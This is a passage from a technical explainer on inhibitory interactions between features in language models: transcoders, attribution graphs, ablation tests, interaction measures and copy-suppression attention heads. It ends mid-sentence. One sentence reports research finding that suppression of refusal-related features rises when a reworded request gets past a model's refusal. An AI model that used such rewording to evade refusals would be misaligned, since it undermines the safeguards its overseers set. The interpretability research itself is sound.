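# Inhibitory interactions between features in language models

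## Features, weights and what counts as inhibition

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Many components contribute to each prediction, some by lowering, for example, the score of a candidate word or the activity of another component. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, call such effects inhibition or suppression. "Inhibition" comes from neuroscience, where an inhibitory neuron makes its targets less likely to fire. In work on language models, the two terms cover at least four different things, and any estimate of how much inhibition a model contains depends heavily on which of them one counts.

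### The parts of a language model

Current language models are almost all transformers, and the usual way of describing their insides goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). At every token position the model holds a vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and each layer then reads from it and adds something to it. No layer overwrites it. After the last layer the vector is therefore a plain sum:

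final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Whatever one layer writes stays there for later layers to read, unless a later layer writes its opposite.

Attention heads and MLP neurons write vectors to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and each head has two sets of weights with separable roles. The QK circuit scores how relevant each earlier position is, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Although attention weights are never negative, the OV matrices have entries of both signs, so a head can attend to the word "river" and write a vector that counts against predicting "river".

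MLP neurons work within a single position. In the simplest version, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a threshold function, ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then writes its output vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated variant. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, a gated neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU and multiplies the result by the other. If the other reading is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it, so the same neuron can promote a word in one context and suppress it in another. The ReLU neuron is a simplification, but inhibition is still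 easiest to understand in it.

The model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so logits have no absolute scale, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out. Lowering one token's logit by 2 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising all the others by 2, so a negative effect on a logit means little as a sign of suppression without a reference point. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measure each logit against the average over the vocabulary. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, use the difference between the logits of two candidate answers.

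Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much of the research works with features instead: properties of the input that the network represents as directions in its activations. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. To find the features they train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

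x ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃ + …

Here each f is a feature's direction and each α is how active the feature is, with nearly all the α's at zero for any one input. A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network but not how the network computed it. To study the computation, researchers train a transcoder, which imitates a whole MLP layer from input to output. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which detects the feature in the layer's input, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activity. A feature S raises the activity of a later feature T if S's decoder vector points partly along T's encoder vector, and lowers it if the decoder vector points partly against the encoder vector. The dot product of these two vectors is the virtual weight from S to T.

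### Four things that go by the name

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines the direct effect of one feature, S, on another, T, as the activation of S times the weight from S to T, on a particular prompt with the attention patterns held fixed. The connection is inhibitory if the weight is negative. T becomes active only if the sum of all such effects on it exceeds a threshold. Suppose S is active at 4 and the weight is −0.5, so S contributes −2. If everything else contributes 5, the total is 3 and T is still active, but more weakly than it would be without S. If everything else contributes 1, the total is −1 and T stays inactive. The effect of an inhibitory connection therefore depends on T's other inputs. In a real example from the same paper, features for well-known people and things suppress features for "can't answer".

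**A negative contribution to a token's logit.** Because the final vector is a sum and the map from it to the logits is close to linear, researchers can work out how much each component added to or subtracted from each token's score. They call this direct logit attribution. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that plays Sudoku. Some heads specialise in a group of cells, such as a column or a box, and they lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of absent digits. Replacing the output of one head covering columns 4 to 6 with that head's average output gave a suppression gap of 1.43 logits in the head's own region, against −0.17 in the control. The head lowers a digit's logit by adding a vector that points away from that digit, so no other feature has to become less active.

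**Writing the opposite of what is already there.** The residual stream has limited room, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by reading a direction and writing its negative. Gerstner and Schütze use the term depletion for neurons that do this, whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. If an early head writes +3 along some direction and a later one writes −3, the result is zero, as if neither had acted. Token suppression, by contrast, pushes a token's score below where it would otherwise have been. Direct logit attribution confuses the two because it shows the early head strongly promoting a token and the later head strongly opposing it, when the model may have used the direction only as temporary storage. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates the problem in a four-layer model where certain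 heads consistently remove the output of earlier ones.

**Two features that rarely occur together** need not affect each other. A feature for Portuguese verse and a feature for tax tables will seldom both be active, because few documents contain both. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that never activate together can still have large virtual weights between them, of either sign. Such a weight does nothing in practice, because the situation in which it would act never arises on real text. But if feature A always suppresses feature B, they never appear together either, so a researcher who discards all weights between features that don't co-occur will discard the strongest inhibition along with the noise. Co-occurrence counts alone can't distinguish the two cases, so one has to switch A off and see whether B becomes active.

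### Additive contributions and interactions

A model that adds up contributions can still rely on inhibition, because some of those contributions can be negative. Negative connections between features and negative contributions to a logit are both terms in a sum.

Researchers usually use "additive mechanism" in a narrower sense. Chughtai and colleagues studied how models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found some heads that respond to "Colosseum" and raise the logits for Italy, Rome and other things connected with the building, and other heads that respond to "country" and raise the logits for many countries, whichever building the prompt names. Both groups raise the logit for "Italy", so it ends up highest. Their definition of additive has three parts: several components each contribute positively to the correct logit, the components differ meaningfully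 in which other tokens they favour, and their combined contributions favour the right answer even where no single component would have picked it. "Additive" here therefore means that the components' contributions to the correct answer are positive, as well as that they sum.

In the strict statistical sense, two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, illustrate this with two small tables. In the additive table, switching on a second variable adds 20 to the outcome in every row. In the other, it adds 20 in the first two rows and 60 in the third, a pattern that no sum of separate effects for the two variables can reproduce. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) expresses this as μ + α + β + γ, where μ is the overall mean, α and β are the features' separate contributions, and γ is the remainder, which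 is zero everywhere if there is no interaction.

A minimal example of inhibition is a ReLU unit with a weight of +1 from feature A, a weight of −1 from feature B and no bias, where each feature is either off (0) or on (1).

| A | B | Sum before the threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit computes "A and not B". Before the threshold, switching B on lowers the sum by 1 whether or not A is present, so B inhibits the unit but does not interact with A. After the threshold, switching B on lowers the output by 1 only if A is present, so the threshold, rather than the negative weight alone, creates the interaction.

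Features can also interact without inhibition. With weights of +1 from both features and a bias of −1, the same unit computes "A and B", and the effect of B depends on A just as much. Real features vary in strength. With A active at 3 and B at 1, the first unit outputs 2, so B weakens the response without blocking it. The unit then computes something closer to "how far A exceeds B" than "A and not B".

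*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) defines "interaction" differently, as the error from explaining each neuron by its single largest incoming feature and ignoring the rest. It studies crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that cover several layers at once. In ordinary crosscoders, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total input to a neuron, by size, so neurons evidently receive many inputs at once. The measure takes absolute values, so it counts a feature that pushes a neuron up the same as one that pushes it down, and it can't show how many of these inputs oppose the others.

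Adding up positive evidence seems insufficient for some sentences. Zhou and colleagues point out that the word "not" favours no particular answer. A model can't correctly continue "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by adding the words that "not" suggests to the words that "amphibian" suggests, because "not" can go with any concept and carries no information about animals. The two have to interact somewhere in the model, though this may or may not involve suppressing amphibians.

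### Why a network needs some way of subtracting

*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network without negative weights cannot compute even some very simple functions. If all the weights are zero or positive and the activation functions never decrease, raising one input while holding the others fixed can never lower the output, whatever the biases are. Each weighted sum in the first layer rises or stays the same, because the increase is multiplied by a number that is not negative, and the activation function preserves this. The same reasoning then applies to each later layer, up to the output.

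"A and not B" requires such a drop, because switching B on while A is on must change the output from 1 to 0. The best a non-negative network can do is output 0.5 in both cases, so it will always be off by at least 0.5 on one of them, however many neurons it has. Wang and colleagues' own counterexample is "exclusive or" (one of A and B, but not both), which a non-negative network can't compute for the same reason.

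The argument assumes that the input represents B as a number that is zero when B is absent and positive when it is present. If the input also included a number that rises when B is absent, a positive weight on that number would be enough, but the negation would then have happened before the first layer. Transformers also have other ways around the theorem. A gated neuron's output can fall as one of its two readings rises. In softmax, raising one position's attention score lowers the attention weights of all the others without any negative weight. Wang and colleagues mention a biological parallel in certain jellyfish, whose neurons only excite one another. These jellyfish can still switch between slow feeding strokes and a fast escape by changing the properties of their neurons' ion channels. The theorem therefore supports only the weaker claim that something in the network must be able to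 make one value fall when another rises, and negative weights are the most direct way to do that.

How much inhibition a network needs is a separate question. Wang and colleagues show that flipping the sign of a single weight lets a small network compute "exclusive or". Markov's theorem, the starting point of *Learning circuits with few negations* (2014), is a more general result from circuit theory. In a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, about log₂(n + 1) NOT gates, rounded up, are enough to compute any function of n on/off inputs, which comes to 20 for a million inputs.

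But using as few negations as possible may be very inefficient. Some functions never require an output to fall when an input rises, so they can be computed without negation, but only with a much larger circuit. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (2025) cites one that ordinary circuits compute at a reasonable size, while circuits without NOT gates need a size that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of n. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) likewise finds that banning negative weights can greatly raise the number of neurons required, even for functions of this kind. So the theory allows for a network with few inhibitory connections and for one that uses them everywhere to reduce its size.

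Counting minus signs won't settle the matter either. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, study networks in which every weight is zero or negative. Two such layers in a row cancel out: the first turns a rise into a fall, and the second turns the fall back into a rise. With four layers and ReLU units, a network of this sort can approximate any function in which raising an input never lowers the output, and it can compute no others. All of its connections inhibit, and yet from input to output it only ever promotes. (Oddly, it is also more capable than its all-positive counterpart, which with ReLU units can manage only convex functions, those that never bend downwards.)

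At least one study has directly measured what a language model loses when it can't subtract. In a Backpack model, each word has a fixed set of vectors, roughly one per sense, and the prediction is a weighted mix of the vectors for the words so far. The weights come from a softmax, so they are never negative. In a sentence about money, the model can give the river sense of "bank" a weight near zero, but it can't use that sense as evidence against anything. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, allowed negative weights by subtracting one softmax from another, and in a financial context the weight on the river sense went to −0.50. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, fell from 24.60 to 23.52, which closed 31% of the gap to an ordinary transformer of the same size, at 21.09. Adding the two softmaxes, which keeps the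 extra components but rules out negative weights, recovered only 28% of that improvement. When the researchers gave the ordinary transformer the same kind of signed attention, its perplexity fell only from 21.09 to 21.00. They had predicted this because the copying matrices in a normal attention head already let it subtract.

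## How suppression is detected in a trained model

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one another and to the model's choice of next token on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. They then replace the MLP layers with these features to get a "replacement model". The largest one for a small 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, so it is only a rough approximation. For any single prompt, however, they can make the match exact by adding constants, called error nodes, that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

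They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. The denominators are the numbers the model divides the residual stream by before each layer to control its size. The only remaining nonlinear step is then each feature's threshold. A feature's total before the threshold is the sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and error nodes, and each contribution is an edge in the graph. As before, the edge from feature S to feature T is the activation of S times the weight from S to T.

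The weight is the sum of all the linear routes from S to T. The direct route through the residual stream gives the virtual weight, and other routes run through attention heads, which carry S's output from one position to another. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so the edge has the same sign as the weight. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the token "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

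Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't show suppression that works by moving attention elsewhere. If S stops a head from attending to a name, and information about that name never reaches T as a result, the graph has no negative edge from S to T. Ameisen's team give a related example with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The same limit applies to *circuit-tracer*, the open-source software that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released for models of up to 14 billion parameters. They cite work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that extends the method to attention.

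Error nodes can also hide suppression. In a joint review by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these nodes are often so prevalent that they block the important circuits. If the transcoder has missed a suppressor, the suppressor will appear at best as a negative edge from an error node, with no indication of what it responds to. The review also describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds in general. Similarly, a negative edge on one prompt is a poor guide to how often S inhibits T.

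An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The pruning algorithm replaces each edge with its absolute value, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and adds up the influence of every path to the output. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. A strong inhibitory edge is as likely to survive as an equally strong positive one, but the influence score doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative. For example, if S inhibits T, and T lowers the logit for "Paris", then S raises that logit along this path, but the score would be the same if S lowered it. Multiplying the original signed edges along the path gives the sign of the effect.

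The software by Hanna and colleagues can also start from the difference between two logits, which provides the reference point that a single logit lacks. For example, a negative edge to "basketball minus football" means that a feature lowers the basketball logit relative to the football logit.

### Targets that never appear in the graph

Attribution graphs contain only active features. This keeps them readable, since a large transcoder has tens of millions of features and nearly all are inactive on any given prompt. However, it also means the graphs don't show suppression that turns a feature off completely.

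Suppose feature T, with a threshold of zero, receives +3 from A and −4 from B. The total is −1, so T is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph, and neither do its edges from A and B. Without B, T would have been active at 3 and might have changed the answer. Had B contributed only −2, T would have been active at 1 and the graph would have included the −2 edge. So the graph shows suppression that weakens a target and leaves out suppression that silences it. Anyone who estimates the amount of inhibition by counting negative edges between features will undercount it, and will miss the strongest cases in particular. (Edges to logits escape this problem, because a logit has no threshold.)

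Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which they ran into when trying to explain why "can't answer" features were inactive. They worked around it by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a familiar name such as Michael Jordan and one with an invented name, "Michael Batkin", and looking at every feature that was active on at least one of the two. A researcher can then add those features to the graph by hand.

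A feature may be active on one prompt and inactive on the other simply because nothing in the other prompt drives it. The last step distinguishes this case from suppression, because the graph then shows the feature's inputs. If T is suppressed, it has inputs such as +3 and −4; if nothing drives it, it has no substantial positive input. However, the researcher must already suspect what to contrast to use this approach.

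Ameisen's team also suggest running ablations and listing the inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active, which would need no such guess. T would be on that list, since removing B is enough to activate it. But if another feature, C, also contributed −4, T's total would be −5. Removing either B or C would bring it only to −1, so T would activate only if both were removed, and single ablations would miss it. For a ten-token prompt with a hundred active features per token, testing every feature takes 1,000 ablations, while testing every pair takes about half a million.

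Looking at weights that hold across all prompts doesn't avoid the problem either. Many large virtual weights are interference that real text never brings into play, and Ameisen's team warn that filtering them out by co-occurrence also removes important inhibitory weights. Their own filter multiplies each virtual weight by a co-activation statistic:

filtered weight = virtual weight × average activation of S, weighted by how active T is

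A virtual weight of +0.1 whose source has an average activation of 2 when the target is active gets a filtered value of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A virtual weight of −5 whose source always silences the target gets −5 × 0 = 0, because the source is never active when the target is. The researchers therefore concede that the statistic doesn't handle inhibition well.

They also checked how many weights are ever used on real text, with a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens. Large negative weights were much rarer among pairs of features that were ever active together than among all pairs, as would be expected if the negative weights prevented their targets from activating. But a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights also joined features that were never active together. A positive weight can't prevent its target from activating, so these weights must be unused for some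 other reason, which probably also explains many of the unused negative ones.

### Scoring inactive features

Swain and Dutta (2026) observe in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that about 99% of transcoder features are inactive on any prompt. A feature may be inactive because the input doesn't drive it, or because the input does drive it but other features suppress it. To try to identify suppressed features more systematically, they score each feature by multiplying three terms.

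- Drive is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream, averaged over the prompt.
- Suppression strength is the sum, over all active features with a negative weight to this one, of the size of the weight times the activation.
- Criticality is the share of prompts on which removing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the way under study.

Unlike an attribution graph, the first two can be computed for a feature that never crosses its threshold. Swain and Dutta apply the score to features involved in refusing harmful requests and report that suppression of these features rises when a reworded request gets past the refusal.

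The score has problems as a definition of suppression because the residual stream already includes what the suppressors wrote to it, so "drive" measures what is left after suppression. In the example above, T's drive would be 3 − 4 = −1. Swain and Dutta count a feature as suppressed only if its drive is positive, so T wouldn't qualify even though B silences it completely. The score suits features whose total is positive but below a threshold above zero. Adding the suppression strength back to the drive (−1 + 4 = 3) would better estimate how active the feature would be without its suppressors.

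Another difficulty is that a feature with little drive and little suppression can score as high as one with plenty of both. This happens because the researchers standardize drive and suppression strength before multiplying them, which makes below-average values negative, and the product of two negative values is positive. They also consider only features that are more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. This is the contrasting-pairs strategy on a larger scale, and it cannot find a feature that is inactive on every prompt in the collection.

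Attribution graphs can also reveal suppressors in other kinds of model. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds them for an image-generating diffusion model and identifies features whose negative edges suppress a competing concept. The usual way of choosing which features to manipulate, ranking them by how active they are on a concept, would miss these. Switching the image from one concept to the other required intervening on both the features of the concept present and those suppressing the alternative.

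An output that no longer responds to a feature may still receive a usable signal. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show this in a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into 4 dimensions and reconstructs them. They gave two of the features, A and B, exactly opposite directions, then trained the network to stop outputting B while keeping the encoder fixed. Afterwards, B's output scored 0.505 at distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring only the output's bias to its old value raised the score to 0.815, because the signal was still present but below the output's threshold.

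They also tried removing the threshold's effect in a cruder way, by taking the absolute value of B's total. This made the output much larger, but in all 100 models it was larger for inputs containing only A than for inputs containing only B, because A pushes the total further below zero. So when an intervention makes a silent feature active, one should also check that the feature stays silent on inputs that lack the thing it is supposed to detect. Samanta and colleagues tested A alone, B alone, both together, unrelated features, and an empty input. (In their model the suppression comes from a bias rather than from another feature, and restoring the bias raised the score only to 0.538 in a version with an extra layer.)

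### Removing a feature and watching the rest

The most direct test is to remove a feature and record what happens to all the later ones. This can reveal inactive targets without guessing them in advance. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied this test to 120 features of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and found 52,116 strong, consistent effects. The later feature became less active in 80.1% of them and more active in the rest.

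In the 80% that the paper calls "inhibitory", the target falls when its source is removed, so the source was promoting the target, not inhibiting it in the sense used so far. That kind of inhibition occurs in the other 20%, where the target rises when the source is removed. Kendiukhov describes these cases as disinhibition.

If removing a feature raises a target's activation, the feature does not necessarily inhibit that target directly, because the experiment measures the total effect of the removal, including whatever passes through intermediate features. If feature S promotes M and M inhibits T, removing S will raise T even if S has no negative weight to T. Normalization can have a similar effect, since removing a vector from the residual stream usually makes the denominator smaller, which slightly scales up everything else that later features receive. Later components may also compensate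 for the loss, a phenomenon known as self-repair. It makes sense to use both attribution graphs and removal experiments, because an attribution graph separates direct from indirect effects, while a removal experiment includes the inactive targets that the graph omits.

The software by Hanna and colleagues lets users set any feature at any position to any value and see the new activations of all the others, without building a graph first. Ameisen and colleagues often set a feature to the negative of its original activation, because setting it to zero had too little effect on the output. Hanna's team used larger multiples in one demonstration. To change a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, they multiplied the activations of "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features to ten times their original value.

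Reversing the sign of a suspected inhibitor can give a misleading result. Suppose feature T receives −1 from A and −4 from B. Reversing B's sign changes T's total input to −1 + 4 = 3, and T activates. This would appear to show that B had been suppressing T, even though nothing else on that prompt was driving T. Setting B to zero avoids the error because it leaves T at −1, still inactive.

Some of these tests are also almost bound to succeed. Ameisen's team point out that when attention patterns are frozen, the direct effect of S on T nearly has to match the edge in the graph, because both come from the same linear weights. The experiment therefore mainly tests knock-on effects, such as whether the change in T alters the output. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature.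 That is fairly good, but the comparison used absolute values and covered only features already in the graph. It therefore doesn't show whether removing an inhibitor makes its target rise as predicted, or how often removing one activates a target that was silent.

### The two-by-two test

None of this establishes an interaction in the statistical sense, where the effect of B depends on whether A is present. To test for that, one measures the target, f, in four conditions and computes

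f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

If the effects are additive, the result is zero. In the running example, A contributes +3 to T and B contributes −4. Before the threshold, the result is −1 − 3 + 4 + 0 = 0, so there is no interaction. After the threshold, it is 0 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −3, the same kind of interaction as in the "A and not B" unit.

| Target | Neither | A only | B only | A and B | Result |
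|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T before the threshold | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| T after the threshold | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| T after the threshold, with a constant +5 from elsewhere | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A unit that needs both A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A unit that either A or B can fully activate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The table also shows why the test can't be used to detect inhibition. In the third row, B still lowers T by 4, but the result is zero because T stays above its threshold throughout. In the last row, the result is negative because the two causes are redundant, although there is no inhibition. Telling redundancy from inhibition requires looking at the separate conditions. Adding B to A leaves the redundant unit at 1 but lowers T from 3 to 0.

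*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds features in Gemma 2 2B that are specific to French. Removing several of them together has what the paper calls a synergistic effect on the model's prediction error for French text, with no such effect for other languages. The features therefore don't contribute independently to that error, but this could easily be because each partly compensates for the loss of the others. Prediction error is also a nonlinear function of the logits, so contributions that add up perfectly in the logits can still look synergistic in the error.

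Ameisen and colleagues use the zero before the threshold to derive a "parallelogram constraint", a general limit on what any one feature can compute. For example, a feature that is supposed to detect sums equal to 5 might read the two numbers separately. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must then together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs of sums use the same four inputs. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature will fire on a wrong sum. The model therefore needs intermediate features that recognize particular combinations of digits, and these appear in its attribution graphs. A rule with exceptions may likewise need an intermediate feature for the exception. The observed suppression will then come from that feature and not directly from the words in the prompt.

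### Inputs that excite and inhibit at once

Research on vision models offers another way to find suppression, which starts from the choice of inputs. Researchers usually study a feature through the images that activate it most. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that the images that push a feature furthest below zero are not a good guide to its inhibition. ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so lowering a total from −1 to −10 doesn't change the feature's output. A negative weight is useful only where the feature would otherwise have fired by mistake, as a banana detector might on a duck's bill.

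Images with the most negative totals are also hard to interpret, as an experiment with 48 people confirmed. Participants saw six images that strongly activated a feature of the image classifier InceptionV1, then picked which of nine other images would activate it most and which would activate it least. The experiment used 15 features from each of three layers. People were good at finding the most activating image in all three layers, but significantly better at finding the least activating one in the first layer than in the middle or late layer (p ≈ 0.00001). The first layer has intuitive opposites, such as orange above black and black above orange, but a dog's face has no obvious opposite.

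Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for images that excite and inhibit a feature at once, which they call maximally tense. For each image, they multiply the activation of each unit in an earlier layer by the gradient, which measures how much the feature would change if that unit changed slightly. They then add up the positive and negative products separately. A plain patch of colour might score 0 and 0, and a tense image 8 and 8. The feature's total is about zero for both, but the negative weights make a difference only in the tense image. The method depends on the products adding up to roughly the feature's actual value. This held across most layers but failed for individual pixels and in networks that use batch normalization.

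One of their cases is a unit that detects curves. Some of its tense images contain a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and a curve in an opposing orientation in another, so a heat map of the two sums shows which curve excites the unit and which inhibits it. In other images, both effects come from the same spot, so the researchers generate two artificial images, one that exaggerates what excites the unit and one that exaggerates what inhibits it.

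The selection step can also be applied to text. Feature T in the earlier example has a positive sum of 3 and a negative sum of 4, so searching a collection of texts for prompts where both sums are large would find that example even though T is inactive. The search still has to include T among the features it checks.

Superposition makes the results harder to interpret. Hamblin's team trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6 units, the network had to represent the inputs in overlapping directions, and each input sent both positive and negative contributions to unrelated outputs. These contributions cancelled well enough to keep the answers mostly right. Such an input still counts as tense by the measure just described, which could lead a researcher to look for an exception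 that the negative weights don't encode.

In small networks, researchers can tell which effects are spurious because they know the function the network computes. For InceptionV1, the researchers reasoned that interference should make the same image tense for many unrelated features. They took 20 units per layer, collected the images with the largest contributions for each, and measured what share of the collected images were distinct. This share is 1 if no image appears twice and 0.05 if all 20 lists are the same. For ordinary lists of the most activating images, it was close to 1 in every layer. For tense images, it fell substantially in the deeper layers. Many of the shared images contained a single clear object, such as a bird or an emergency vehicle, so unusual clutter probably doesn't explain the overlap.

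This is good evidence that much of the apparent tension in deep layers comes from overlapping directions. It isn't conclusive, because a real suppressor with many targets would also make the same images tense for many features. Tension is most convincing as a sign of a real exception when it is limited to one feature or a few related ones.

### Why negative correlation isn't enough

Suppose one feature in a language model detects the word "Monday" and another detects "Tuesday", and each is active on one token in 1,000. If they were independent, both would be active on about 150 tokens out of 150 million. But they are never active together, because no token is both words. This negative correlation comes from the text and doesn't require a connection between the features.

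Two features in the same layer of a transcoder can't inhibit each other within that layer, because both read the residual stream before either writes to it. The transcoder can even create a negative correlation between features by itself. Some versions keep only the k most active features and set the rest to zero, so a strong feature can cause a weaker one to be zeroed even when the language model has no corresponding inhibition.

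A negative weight between two features that never occur together doesn't prove that one suppresses the other, because the lack of co-occurrence may have caused the negative weight. Samanta and colleagues varied how often two features occurred together in training runs where the encoder chose its own directions. The two features ended up in nearly opposite directions in 13 of 240 runs with no restriction on co-occurrence, and in 116 of 240 with the strongest restriction. (The restriction also changed how often each feature occurred, so co-occurrence may not be the whole explanation.) A feature that writes along one of two opposite directions will have a negative weight to any feature that reads the other. Monday and Tuesday could therefore have a negative weight between them because they never occur together, even if that weight has never suppressed either one.

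Agreement between correlations and interventions can also mislead. For three pairs of layers, Kendiukhov found that 91% to 95% of the features that responded to a removal also appeared in a separate graph of co-active features, and took this as validation of both methods. But that graph contained 4,101 to 4,369 of the 4,608 features in the later layer, or 89% to 95%, so features picked at random would have overlapped with it about as much. The two analyses also started from entirely different source features, so the overlap can't confirm any particular connection.

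The decisive test of whether one feature suppresses another is to remove the first while something else is driving the second. Removing "Monday" from an ordinary sentence about Monday is a weak test because, if nothing there supports "Tuesday", it will stay inactive whether or not "Monday" was inhibiting it. A prompt such as "They moved the meeting from Monday to" is better, provided that the Monday feature is active at the last position and other features support Tuesday. One then sets the Monday feature to zero in the original model, leaves attention free to change, and checks whether a later Tuesday feature rises. Removing an unrelated feature of similar size controls for normalization.

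If the Tuesday feature rises only when the Monday feature is removed, Monday was inhibiting it on that prompt, and the edges show whether it did so directly or through other features. If Tuesday doesn't rise, another feature may still be suppressing it, so one can also run the reverse experiment by switching Monday on at its usual strength in a sentence where Tuesday is active. If Tuesday then falls, the model has a connection that can inhibit it. Whether that connection ever matters depends on how often both features receive support in real text.

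## Attention heads that lower a token's score or divert attention

GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the heads responsible. They called the task indirect object identification, because the model has to name the person who receives the drink. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits. Yet two of the heads that most affect the answer consistently reduce this preference.

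Wang and colleagues found these heads by replacing the vector that each head sends directly to the output with the one it produces for a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, the replacement reduced Mary's lead. These "name movers" attend to a name, usually the right one, and raise its logit. For heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10, counting from zero), the replacement increased Mary's lead. These "negative name movers" attend to names in the same way but lower their logits. If the sign of their output were flipped, the name they attend to would be among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

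### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared, and write a vector to the residual stream that raises its logit. Head 10.7 forms its query largely from this prediction, so it attends to the earlier token that matches it, "love". It then writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", leaving more probability for "war".

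This also explains the behaviour on Mary and John. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers its score, as it would for any other word the model is about to copy. The reduction is too small to change the model's answer.

Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights, which can be used to test the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every token's logit if it attended only to one given token. The results form a square table with a column for each attended token, and the diagonal entries show how each token affects its own logit. If the head suppresses copying, these entries should be among the most negative. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

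Results on real text were similar. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Sometimes the head suppressed a closely related token even more strongly. For example, attention to "prisons" can lower the score of "prison".

To test the head's attention, the researchers used the vector that predicts a given token as the query and calculated the attention score it would give every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token itself got the highest score in 95.72% of cases. As a control, they used the current word as the query instead, and the match was much weaker. They needed this control because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might simply have been attending to earlier copies of the current word.

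Weights show what a head would do in an idealized setting. To find out how much of its behaviour on real text this mechanism explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

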